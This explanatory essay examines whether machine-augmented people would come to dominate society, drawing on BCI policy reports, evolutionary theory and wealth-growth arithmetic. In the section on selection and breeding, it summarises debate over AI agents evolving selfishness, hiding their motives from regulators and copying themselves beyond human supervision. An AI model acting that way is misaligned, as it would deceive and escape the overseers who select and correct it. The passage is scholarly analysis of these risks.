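# Competition among machine-augmented humans, and whether dominance by the most augmented is desirable

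## Machine augmentation and the argument from competition

Machine augmentation means raising a person's abilities above the ordinary human range by coupling that person to machines, whether wearables, implants or software. The argument from competition concerns a society whose members are free to augment themselves. Those who do so most may gain wealth, power and numbers faster than everyone else. If this continues, they may become dominant, meaning they hold most of the society's resources and have decisive influence over its collective decisions. Whether that would happen is a factual question about technology, economics and perhaps biology, and answering it doesn't settle the moral question of whether it would be bad.

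Much of the writing on machine augmentation is about brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, defines them as electronic systems, in the brain or on the head, that let a person operate a computer, robot or other device with brain signals. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain, so that information travels in both directions. People can also couple to machines through ordinary software, with no device in or on the head. A more speculative form of augmentation is the upload, a running copy of a human mind on a computer.

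### Where augmentation begins

*Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), which the policy institute RAND produced with the Centre for Future Generations, presents a framework, tried out in two workshops, for separating augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and optimisation. It describes augmentation as taking physical, cognitive, affective or moral capacities beyond "what might be considered typical or average". "Typical" and "average" set very different standards. About half of all people are above average at any given thing, so a device that raised a poor memory to slightly above average would count as augmentation only by the second standard. The stricter reading, which requires the person to exceed the typical range, is better because otherwise augmentation would include optimisation.

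Treatment acts on a disease. Rehabilitation restores a function that illness or injury took away, or supplies one that most people have. Optimisation improves a healthy person's abilities within the ordinary range, as sleep and training do, while augmentation raises them above that range.

The philosopher Emma Gordon and the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, draw the line by purpose instead, separating "enhancement BCIs", meaning invasive devices for non-medical ends, from medical ones. Purpose and range usually lead to the same classification, but if an implant let a paralysed patient steer a cursor faster than any hand could, she would have both a medical device and an augmented ability.

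Ordinary tool use is harder to separate from augmentation. The driver of an excavator shifts more earth than any unaided human could, and nobody would call the driver augmented. Part of the difference is how far the machine takes part in the person's perceiving, remembering and deciding. An excavator carries out its driver's decisions, whereas a device that supplied the right name whenever its wearer saw a face would do some of the wearer's remembering. Familiarity also matters. Writing extends memory well beyond what anyone could manage unaided, but where nearly everyone can write, it counts as an ordinary ability. Both differences are matters of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between tool use and augmentation. This weakens the argument only a little, because a competitor's advantage comes from the gap in ability between people, whether or not its source is called augmentation. RAND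 came to a similar view about policy, that the problems depend mainly on how and where people use the technology, what expectations it creates and how adoption spreads risk, control and opportunity, and much less on whether a particular application qualifies as augmentation.

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve. Although it is a machine in permanent contact with its user's nervous system, under the definition it is rehabilitation rather than augmentation, because it gives a deaf person some of the hearing that most people already have. If an engineer altered the processor so that its user could also hear ultrasound, much the same hardware would count as augmentation, so being implanted does not by itself make a device an augmentation.

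A person who directs AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can count as augmented even though nothing touches the person's body. The definition includes software as a form of coupling, so it covers someone who can use a dozen agents to research, write and code faster than any unaided human could. An obvious objection is that the ability belongs to the agents. A rough test is whether the results would get worse without the person. If they would, person and agents form a working whole, and "augmented" is a fair word for it. If the results would stay the same, the person merely owns a productive asset, as a landlord does. The argument from competition applies in both cases, because an owner can pull ahead of rivals as surely as a skilled worker can, but it concerns augmentation only in the first.

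Most readers probably picture a healthy person with a memory implant. How that implant is classified depends partly on the person's starting point. An implant that gave a woman flawless recall of every document she had ever read would augment her. The same implant, tuned to raise a forgetful but healthy man's recall to the level of his neighbours', would be optimisation. Gordon and Seth's test, which classifies by purpose, would count both as enhancement.

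An upload fits the definition of augmentation poorly, because no separate person remains for the machine to couple with. An upload that ran at human speed with human abilities would be a strange kind of person, but not an augmented one. Uploads matter to the argument because someone could run them faster or make more copies, whereas an implant can make its user richer or cleverer but cannot copy them. The upload is best treated as the limiting case of augmentation, in which the machine has replaced the whole body.

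### What exists in late 2026

In October 2026, RAND and the Centre for Future Generations reported that, despite marketing claims, no commercially available brain-computer interface, whether implant or headset, had yet shown robust augmentation beyond normal human capabilities under real-world conditions. They based this finding on a literature review and interviews with technical and legal experts. The finding doesn't cover devices still in trials, which could exceed normal abilities, or laboratory demonstrations that could do so but fail in everyday use.

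Few implants have got past the trial stage at all. According to NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a paper by staff of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, China became the first country to approve an implantable BCI for commercial use in March 2026, while the United States had none on the market. (The paper is a plea for an American national strategy, so its picture of a Chinese lead calls for some caution.)

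In the latest American step, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, to begin a pivotal trial called LINK in November 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that gathers the evidence a company needs to seek permission to sell its product. The participants have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. Software translates the user's intended movements into computer commands (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). The implant does not cure ALS or restore movement, sensation or natural speech, and it remains investigational. Neuralink counted more than 30 participants by then, but its announcement did not give the new trial's size or length.

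One of Neuralink's results allows a comparison with normal performance. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French dossier compiled from the company's own publications, gives cursor speeds in bits per second, which measure how much information a user conveys by moving and selecting. Able-bodied people with a mouse average 8 to 10. Several participants reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining the movements of ten fingers. For people who cannot move their hands, this is a remarkable recovery of function. It is weak evidence of augmentation, because the figures come from the company, only one participant exceeded the range, and the range is an average that many people with an ordinary mouse must also exceed. On these figures, a healthy person would undergo brain surgery for roughly the cursor speed a mouse already provides.

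The surgery is a serious obstacle in itself. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) found that implants are moving from short laboratory sessions to long-term and home use while the safety evidence remains fragmented. Cohorts are small and sometimes overlap, long-term surveillance is incomplete, and Tu declines to treat any type of implant as generally safe. NSCEB staff write that many implants tend to fail after the first year, often because the signal degrades or the battery gives out, and that only select hospitals can perform most of the operations. They also put a new neurological treatment's chance of going from a first-phase trial to FDA approval at 5.9%, with an average wait of 11.1 years, though that estimate comes from an analysis of drug development and is only a rough guide to devices. A person with paralysis may reasonably accept such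 odds and risks, but a healthy person who wants an edge at work has much less reason to.

Companies and governments do have larger ambitions. GAO (2026) examined how neural implants might enhance human capabilities and improve learning over the next decade, and who would get access. NSCEB staff mention soldiers who control swarms of drones by thought. Subsense, a Californian start-up, wants to bring nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them from a headset, first for patients and eventually for consumers. Its adviser Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that humans will merge with machines, wants to "merge the smartphone with the brain" (IBTimes Australia, *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*). The company is still testing on mice and hopes to start human trials in 2027 at the earliest. If machine augmentation exists on any scale in 2026, it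 therefore consists of people working with AI software, and measuring how much that software helps them requires experiments on people at work.

### From amplifying intelligence to worrying about competition

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) calls the desire for new capacities "as ancient as our species itself". Proposals to raise intelligence with computers date from the mid-twentieth century. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote about an "intelligence-amplifier" in 1956, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a research programme for augmenting human intellect in 1962. They asked what a person and a machine could do together, and concern about how augmented people would fare against everyone else came later.

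In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described scenarios in which competitive selection among advanced minds eliminates consciousness and much of what makes life worth living. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was concerned with political equality. He argued in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) that societies had been moving slowly toward equality and that intelligent machines threatened to reverse this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among a society's members.

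Three years later he extended the worry to people who improve their own brains. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) lists three assumptions behind present laws and customs: that humans have roughly the same intelligence, roughly the same motives, and limited and roughly equal lifespans. People do differ in intelligence, but Hibbard argued that these differences are small compared with the whole range of possible minds. His evidence was that computers had already matched the chess skill that sets Garry Kasparov apart from most people, but were still far from matching the language and movement he shares with everyone. Hibbard added that some people already hold nearly a million times the average person's wealth. If wealth could buy intelligence in proportion, and its owners lived indefinitely, he argued, they would in the end "essentially own and rule the world".

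### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, these worries make an argument of seven steps.

1. People may augment themselves with machines.
2. They will do so unequally, because they differ in means, access and willingness.
3. Augmentation gives an advantage in the competition for wealth, power and numbers.
4. The advantage persists and compounds.
5. So the most augmented come to dominate.
6. Their dominance is undesirable.
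7. So AI meant to serve humanity as a whole should not simply leave the process to run.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, and step 5 is a prediction drawn from them. Step 1, step 6 and the conclusion are moral claims.

The permission in step 1 has respectable support. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, describes the transhumanist position that enhancement technologies should be widely available and that individuals should have broad discretion over which to use. Its opponents, the bioconservatives, generally reject using technology to modify human nature, so they would reject the argument at step 1. *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence*, an undated abstract by Hibbard that comes close to the whole argument, gives a liberal version of the permission, on which people should have access to technologies unless those technologies harm or endanger others. That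 exception is awkward because, if the rest of the argument is sound, augmentation does endanger others, at least in the aggregate, and the permission must be limited. A defender of the argument can answer that each act of augmentation is harmless and only the sum is dangerous, as in many collective problems, but then the permission is provisional from the start.

The safest of the empirical claims is that people will augment unequally, at least with implants. Few hospitals can perform the surgery, and NSCEB staff note that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, have no active coverage for implantable BCIs. Some people will also refuse on principle or out of fear. Software can spread faster and more cheaply, so inequality there would depend less on who has access to a basic version than on how much computing people can pay for and how skillfully they can direct it.

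The argument depends much more on the claim that augmentation gives an advantage. Hibbard concedes that almost any technology helps its users compete against people who do without it, but he singles out mental ability because he considers intelligence "the ultimate source of power in this world". He proposes a practical measure of intelligence, the number of other people a mind can know well, which he puts at about 200 for humans. A mind that knew millions or billions of people well, and understood their dealings in detail, could manipulate economies and elections. The measure suits his purpose because it ties intelligence to influence by definition, but it obscures the question of whether knowing more people would bring proportionally more power, which remains open and cannot be tested with any BCI of 2026.

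For the advantage to persist and compound, the lead has to outlast the device. It can do so even if an implant fails after a year, provided its owner has by then earned money, bought property or won office. Wider adoption is a bigger threat to the lead. If rivals can buy the same augmentation a few years later at a fraction of the price, early users may gain only a head start. Even a growing lead does not become dominance if taxes, votes or coalitions of the less augmented limit it. The claim that a compounding advantage leads to dominance therefore depends on assumptions about institutions as well as technology.

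"Undesirable" in step 6 covers at least two complaints. Hibbard fears that augmented and artificial minds would reduce "natural humans" to second-class citizens. Bostrom's 2004 scenarios are troubling mainly because of what the winners of the competition might lose. Someone who rejects both complaints and thinks more capable people would run things better can accept every factual claim in the argument and still welcome the result.

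The final step also needs a premise that the list leaves out. A bad outcome gives an AI system reason to act only if acting would do less harm than standing aside, and acting could do considerable harm. It might override choices that step 1 permits, and an AI system strong enough to hold back the most augmented people in a society would itself have decisive influence over that society's decisions. The conclusion is modest enough to avoid part of this difficulty, since "not simply leave the process to run" is compatible with measures as mild as spreading access to augmentation and does not require banning it.

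## Whether augmented people would be subject to natural selection

According to the argument from competition, people with an advantage will make up a growing share of the population until they dominate, which sounds like natural selection. If it is, evolutionary theory can help estimate how fast the change would happen and what might stop it, but if the resemblance is only loose, the prediction has to rest on economics and politics.

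### Lewontin's three conditions

The most influential definition of natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who listed three conditions in 1970. Boudry and Friederich set them out in *The Selfish Machine?*, which discusses the evolution of AI. Individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and parents who contribute more to later generations must tend to have offspring who do the same. The conditions don't mention genes, and researchers have applied them to languages, artefacts and computer programs as well as to organisms. In such cases, the "offspring" can be a copy of a file, or a product that a company based on an earlier one.

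Augmentation easily meets the condition of variation, because people will differ in whether they augment themselves, how much and with what.

Inheritance is a harder condition to meet, because an implant leaves the DNA in its user's eggs or sperm unchanged, so the user's children start life without it. But Lewontin's condition requires only that offspring resemble their parents, and parents can pass on an advantage in other ways. They can leave their children money, pay for their implants, teach them to work with AI agents or give them copies of the software. The review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* cites data on 422,374 British people between 1600 and 2022 showing that social status carried over from one generation to the next despite great social change. Some of that persistence is probably genetic, so it overstates the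 effect of money and upbringing. The same data show that people tend to choose partners of similar status. If augmented people mostly had children with one another, more children would grow up with two parents able and willing to pay for augmentation.

However, these channels also carry augmentations between unrelated people. Human genes pass from parents to their own children, but a stranger's child can have the same implant for the same price, and a software company will sell to anyone. Boudry and Friederich call this horizontal transmission and note that it mixes the lines of descent on which natural selection works.

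Whether augmentation meets the condition of differential success depends on what one counts. An augmented investor who makes a fortune and has no children has a biological fitness of zero, but her methods are highly successful if a thousand people imitate them. So whether augmented people are subject to natural selection has different answers for their genes, for their habits and devices, and for uploads, where copying the person copies everything at once.

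### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the effect of selection from the effect of everything else that changes a population:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here z is an individual's value for some trait. For augmentation, z is 1 for an augmented person and 0 for anyone else, so its average, Z, is the augmented share of the population. ΔZ is the change in that share from one generation to the next. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of successors they leave, and W is the average fitness.

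The term with Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and trait, measures selection. It is positive when augmented people leave more successors than others do. The term with E(w × Δz) measures change in transmission. It averages the difference between successors and the individuals they came from, giving more weight to individuals with more successors. In genetics this term includes mutation. Here it includes the children of unaugmented parents who adopt augmentation, and the children of augmented parents who go without. (Someone who lives on from one period to the next can count as his or her own successor, so the term also covers adults who adopt.)

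Suppose that 10 of 100 people are augmented, that each leaves 1.2 successors on average while everyone else leaves 1, and that successors always resemble their predecessors. The next generation has 12 augmented people and 90 others, so the augmented share rises from 10% to 12 in 102, or 11.8%. In the equation, W is 1.02 and the covariance is 0.12 − (1.02 × 0.1) = 0.018. Dividing 0.018 by 1.02 gives the gain of 1.8 percentage points.

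Suppose a fifth of the others also adopt augmentation. Eighteen of the 90 become augmented, which brings the augmented total to 30 out of 102, or 29.4%. The transmission term is 0.18 / 1.02, or 17.6 percentage points, so adoption raises the augmented share ten times as much as selection does.

The outcome depends heavily on what happens to the successors. In every row below, augmented people have the same 20% advantage in fitness.

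| What happens to successors | Selection | Transmission | New augmented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resemble their predecessors | +1.8 points | 0 | 11.8% |
| Successors of the augmented keep it, and a fifth of the others adopt | +1.8 points | +17.6 points | 29.4% |
| A fifth of all successors adopt, whoever their parents are | +1.8 points | +8.2 points | 20.0% |
| Nobody in the next generation is augmented | +1.8 points | −11.8 points | 0% |

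If a fifth of all successors adopt augmentation regardless of parentage, the augmented share ends at 20%, whatever the fitness of augmented people. Their extra children make no difference because those children are no more likely than anyone else's to be augmented. The augmented share can also fall despite the 20% fitness advantage when only some of the successors of augmented people lack augmentation. If nobody else adopts it, at least 85% of those successors must be augmented to prevent a fall.

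The numbers are invented, so the ratio of ten isn't a forecast. But in this example, adoption by only 2% of unaugmented people would match the effect of selection, and 2% in a human generation would be very slow for a consumer product. Among ordinary people with children, augmentation would therefore probably spread mostly through adoption.

Selection and adoption affect unaugmented people differently, which matters for the argument from competition. Selection makes their descendants a smaller part of the population, whereas adoption means the same families remain and become augmented. Fast adoption therefore makes displacement less likely, although it may give people who would rather not adopt less choice.

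### Economic success and number of children

The example assumed that augmented people leave more successors. If augmentation mainly raised earnings, its effect on biological fitness would depend on whether higher earners have more children, and they haven't always done so.

According to the review of socio-economic status, about 15,000 wills left by English men between the 16th and 20th centuries show that the wealthiest had nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. Higher child mortality among the poor probably contributed. As countries around the world industrialised, people with higher incomes generally came to have fewer children than those with lower incomes. More recently, this pattern seems to have been reversing in a number of rich countries, probably in part because family policies and flexible work have made it easier to combine a career with children.

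Genetic studies generally find that natural selection in modern populations is working against variants associated with more education, though the effects appear small. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) cites Beauchamp (2016) and Kong and colleagues (2017) among the studies that found selection in these populations.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's own study used 409,629 British people of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a research database. For each person they calculated 33 polygenic scores, each of which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or years of schooling. They then measured the slope of the relationship between each score and a person's number of children, relative to the average for people born in the same year. Because the scores are on a standard scale, this slope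 is essentially the selection term of the Price equation. It differed significantly from zero for 23 of the 33 scores, and scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health went with fewer children.

Their explanation comes from economics. Suppose that an implant doubles a woman's hourly wage. She can now afford more children, which economists call the income effect. But every hour she spends on a child now costs her twice as much in lost pay, which is the substitution effect. In Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's model, a small rise in the wage changes the value of having another child by

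−b × u′(Y) − b × Y × u″(Y)

where b is the time a child takes, Y is income and u(Y) is the satisfaction that income brings. The first part is the substitution effect and is negative. The second is the income effect, and it is positive because u″ is negative, meaning that each extra pound matters less to someone who already has more. Under the model's assumptions, the substitution effect wins at low incomes and the two roughly balance at high ones.

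The data fit this quite well. Selection was typically several times stronger in the lowest income group than in the highest, and stronger among people who lived without a partner and so had less help with childcare. However, educational attainment, a crude measure of earning power, accounted for only about a quarter of the typical effect. The slopes are also correlations and don't show that the variants cause people to have fewer children. This matters less than it might seem, since natural selection depends only on the correlation.

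The pattern also differs by sex. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women, and cites similar results from Norway and Finland. In a long-running study in Wisconsin, by contrast, a genetic predisposition to education reduced reproductive success only in men.

None of these studies is about augmentation, but they undermine the assumption that people who get ahead will also have more children. An implant that raised wages without making childcare any faster could easily reduce its users' fertility, especially among those who weren't already rich. A machine that took over much of the childcare might have the opposite effect. The argument from competition refers to "wealth, power and numbers" together, but on present evidence an advantage in wealth is a poor predictor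 of an advantage in numbers.

### Evolutionary disequilibrium, and how uploads would end it

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom argues that successful people have so few children, even though evolution shaped them to reproduce, because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Their inherited dispositions evolved under different conditions and don't maximise reproduction under present ones. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly anyone does this. People evolved to want sex and to care for children, and contraception lets them have sex without having children.

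Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, evolution would gradually close the gap. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural change could close it sooner. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and in which, according to a study from the 1950s, the average woman had nine children. Such a group could refuse every form of augmentation and still outnumber the augmented in the long run.

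Biology also slows population growth. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about a decade and a half to mature. Implants don't change this, but uploading would, because a computer could copy an upload almost at once and the copy would be an adult from the start. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less.

Copying would also weaken the restraint that comes from people's preferences. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 uploads have no wish to copy themselves, but the last one does, and it and all its copies copy themselves once a week. After ten weeks there are 1,024 of them, and the other 999 are a minority even though none of them has changed. Lewontin's conditions hold here about as strictly as they do anywhere. The uploads vary in their willingness to copy themselves, their copies inherit it almost perfectly, and it directly determines how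 many successors each upload leaves.

Bostrom argues that economic growth couldn't keep up with a population of uploads that copied themselves without restraint. The population would grow exponentially, while resources would grow only polynomially, even if settlers spread through space at the speed of light. Average income would then fall towards subsistence, and a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt. This prediction assumes that uploading is possible and that nobody limits copying, though the computers needed to run these minds would be an obvious place to impose a limit. If both assumptions hold, the evidence from modern fertility is no longer reassuring, because it comes from a species that reproduces slowly and mostly doesn't want many children.

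### Blind selection and breeding

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI and tends to produce selfish behaviour. In his account, companies adopt whichever agents work best, and agents with weaker scruples tend to work better because they have more options. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told never to break the law can do, and sometimes more. Since new versions of an AI could follow one another within minutes, selection could act on them much faster than on any animal.

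Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. The conditions are a minimum, and many processes meet them without much resembling the evolution of wild animals. They describe the differences using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places an evolving population along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals reproduce, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Wild animals and plants are near the Darwinian end of most of these dimensions. Boudry and Friederich place AI far from that end because its developers copy ideas from one another, often redesign a system from scratch, and above all choose what to keep with some foresight.

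Dogs are their main example. Breeders have changed dogs by selection that fully satisfies Lewontin's conditions, and many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders wanted those traits and killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. They think Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection. They also point out that competition made air travel safer over the decades because passengers and regulators demanded safety.

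This reply is convincing against the claim that competition automatically breeds selfishness, but it is less reassuring about whether the results would be safe. As Boudry and Friederich note, breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could deliberately select for lethal machines. Boudry and Friederich's examples of safer technology also required buyers and regulators who could recognise a dangerous product. Buyers and regulators might not recognise the danger in an AI system that understood the selection criteria and hid its motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that such deception already presupposes a selfish motive, so it can't explain how selfishness first evolved. That is a fair point about Darwinian explanation, but it wouldn't make a deceptive system any safer. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed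 without human supervision.

### Which description fits augmented people

Augmented people look even less Darwinian than AI products on several of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions. Engineers design the devices, improvements can come in large jumps, and rivals can buy within a year an advantage that would take generations to spread by inheritance. Success would also depend less on intrinsic features. If rich people adopt the devices first and then do well, some of their success comes from having been rich, so comparing augmented with unaugmented people would overstate the devices' effect.

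Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control which of its members reproduce. Nobody has such control over augmented people, and in a free society nobody should, so no breeder can select them for gentleness or for the good of the whole. Their choices aren't blind, because people have reasons for buying implants, but those reasons usually concern their own lives rather than the combined effect of everyone's choices. Boudry and Friederich similarly concede that competition among companies can lead to results that none of them intended.

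The devices are closer to domesticated animals, because people select them. The FDA decides which implants may be sold in the United States, surgeons decide whom to operate on, and buyers reject products that hurt them. These people consider one device and one patient at a time. An implant could pass every safety test and still give its users an advantage that was bad for everyone else, and regulators and surgeons would have no reason to reject it for that.

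Natural selection therefore poorly describes how augmentation would affect people who still have children in the usual way. It would act more slowly than adoption and might well select against the augmented. Their growing share of wealth would instead reflect market selection, which doesn't depend on having children. Darwinian theory is a good fit for uploads that copy themselves freely, and Hendrycks's worry about selfishness applies more easily to them than to people with implants.

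### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

So far the individual person has been the unit that varies and leaves successors. But in 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued that humans and AI could become "an integrated evolutionary individual subject to selection at the collective level" (article opening reprinted in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). Such mergers have happened before. Independent genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells formed multicellular organisms. The complex cells of plants and animals descend from the union of two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium.

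Rainey and Hochberg consider the idea speculative but think some of the mechanisms are already visible. According to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, AI systems influence which partners people meet and what careers they have, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and people who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it hard to manage without it. In one possible future, humans would handle reproduction and supply energy, while AI would be the hub for information.

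Selection can act on a combination of human and AI only if the combination reproduces and its offspring resemble it. Dependence alone isn't enough, since a diabetic depends on insulin without forming an evolutionary unit with the factory that makes it. The AI that Rainey and Hochberg describe is spread across the world and doesn't replicate. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) accepts that such a system could change the conditions under which humans evolve, but remains largely outside full Darwinian individuality unless the composite reproduces.

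Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, described a simple way to make AI heritable. A society could require everyone to have an AI device and require parents to copy its contents onto their children's devices. Each family would then pass on its genes together with an AI that its members had shaped, and selection could act on the pair. Something similar happens informally when a child gets a parent's old phone with the apps still on it.

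Rainey cites an experiment on bacteria as evidence that outside rules can create a unit of selection. His group put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent cells, otherwise identical, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to yellow, the colour of an even mixture, the mixture survived because selection on whole communities overcame the green cells' advantage within each one.

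The experiment shows that the mechanism works in bacteria when an outsider enforces it. Family lines would be much harder to keep distinct among people with AI devices. A manufacturer's software update would reach every family and could overwrite much of what parents had passed on. A state would also have to prevent people from switching to a better product, and people would have strong reasons to switch. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group might use transmission to favour its own goals, which seems a more immediate danger than the evolution of a new kind of organism.

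Natural selection may be more likely to act on augmented people through businesses than through families. In his 2026 paper, Rainey points out that companies vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were held in a portable AI system, its owners could copy that system into a new setting and recruit new staff to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, and market competition could select among lineages of companies. Staff would probably keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines.

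Hochberg, in the Max Planck summary, calls a transition of this kind "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier ones led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the combined organisms, but their parts lost much of their independence. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, gave up most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position even though they made the AI, because selection on the composite would not depend on which part came first. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what would make such a composite a single mind as well as a single unit of selection. If the composite did become a unit and the AI component made most of the decisions, the people most closely coupled to machines could be on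 the winning side but have little influence over what it did.

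## How an advantage becomes dominance

Even if natural selection does little to make augmented people more numerous, market selection could make them much richer. In market selection, some people's share of wealth grows at the expense of others' through saving, investment and competition. Whether this would lead to dominance depends partly on what "dominance" means, since it covers outcomes that can occur separately.

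In the argument from competition, dominance means both holding most of the wealth and controlling collective decisions. A group can have one without the other. People who own 60% of a country could still lose every vote on taxation if they made up 1% of the electorate, and a junta can run a country while owning little of it. Some people use "dominance" for a more drastic outcome in which everyone else disappears, but a group can have both wealth and control without that happening.

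Bostrom's 2004 essay draws a related distinction between two ways of being outcompeted, either of which could happen to unaugmented people. The losers in his scenarios are "eudaemonic agents", who keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. In the first, competitors gradually obtain everything these agents own, and the agents die out. In the second, the agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and its wealth keep shrinking.

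What happened to unaugmented people would depend heavily on property rights. If governments enforced these strictly, unaugmented people would keep what they already had, although Bostrom expects that more efficient competitors would get to most unclaimed resources first. He doubts that enforcement would always hold. Very powerful agents could take property in a coup or through a series of small assaults, or influence governments to pass laws that unfairly favoured them. With augmented people, influence over legislation seems the most realistic danger, since it needs no violence and closely resembles ordinary lobbying. It would also let them use their wealth to control decisions, which could then make them wealthier.

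Open conflict wouldn't necessarily wipe out the weaker side, even though an ecologist might expect the less efficient of two species in the same niche to die out. Bostrom points out that people can form alliances, and that these probably wouldn't divide neatly between the more and the less efficient. Some of the less efficient could bargain their way into the winning coalition. If advanced minds could also bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those members would be safe for good. Nobody knows whether such commitments are possible, and they wouldn't protect anyone left out of the winning coalition.

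### The arithmetic of a growing share

Suppose that the combined wealth of augmented people grows at a continuous rate a, and everyone else's at a lower rate b. The growth advantage is g = a − b. If augmented people start with a share s₀ of all wealth, then after t years the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's is

s₀ / (1 − s₀) × e^(gt)

and their share of the total is

s(t) = s₀e^(gt) / (1 − s₀ + s₀e^(gt))

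Augmented people's share of wealth follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. If they start with 1% of all wealth, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's is 1 to 99, so they reach half when e^(gt) equals 99. That takes ln(99)/g years, or about 4.6/g.

| Growth advantage | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
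|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 120 | 230 | 340 |
| 10 points a year | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 50 points a year | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The share changes at a rate of g × s × (1 − s), which is the selection term of the Price equation in continuous form, with money in place of offspring. At a 10-point advantage, augmented people gain about a tenth of a percentage point a year at the start, but 2.5 points a year once they hold half of all wealth. More than half of the 46 years have passed by the time they own a tenth. A society that reacted only once the concentration of wealth was conspicuous would therefore have less time left than it might think.

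Everyone else can still grow richer while augmented people pull ahead. If augmented people's wealth grows at a continuous 12% a year and everyone else's at 2%, then after 46 years augmented people have about 250 times their starting wealth and everyone else has 2.5 times theirs. This is Bostrom's second sense of being outcompeted, in which people fall behind without losing anything in absolute terms. Whether that harms them is a separate moral question.

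Half of all wealth is also an arbitrary threshold, because control of decisions could come much earlier where money buys elections and much later where it doesn't.

The formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves the augmented group. If most people adopted augmentation, augmented people would hold most of the wealth, but that would not mean anyone dominated anyone else. The formula also assumes that the advantage lasts. For the augmented group's share to rise from 1% to half, its wealth has to grow by a factor of 99 relative to everyone else's. If a 10-point growth advantage disappears after five years, the augmented share stops rising at 1.6%.

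### Hibbard's feedback loop

Hibbard's 2011 abstract *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* gives a reason why the advantage might last. If money buys a larger brain and therefore greater intelligence, and intelligence earns money, then wealth and intelligence will increase each other, and the gap in intelligence between rich and poor will widen. Hibbard applies this to the machines that serve different people as well as to the people themselves, so someone who could pay for a larger AI system would gain the same growing advantage without an implant.

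Hibbard also predicts that the cleverest people will use languages too difficult for anyone else ever to master, and that most people will therefore lose any part in social decisions. They could keep their votes and much of their property and still be unable to follow debates among the people in charge. He expects politics to make this worse. He thinks there will be political will to stop AI from taking control of all humans, but that politics will probably favour combining AI with people who are already rich and powerful.

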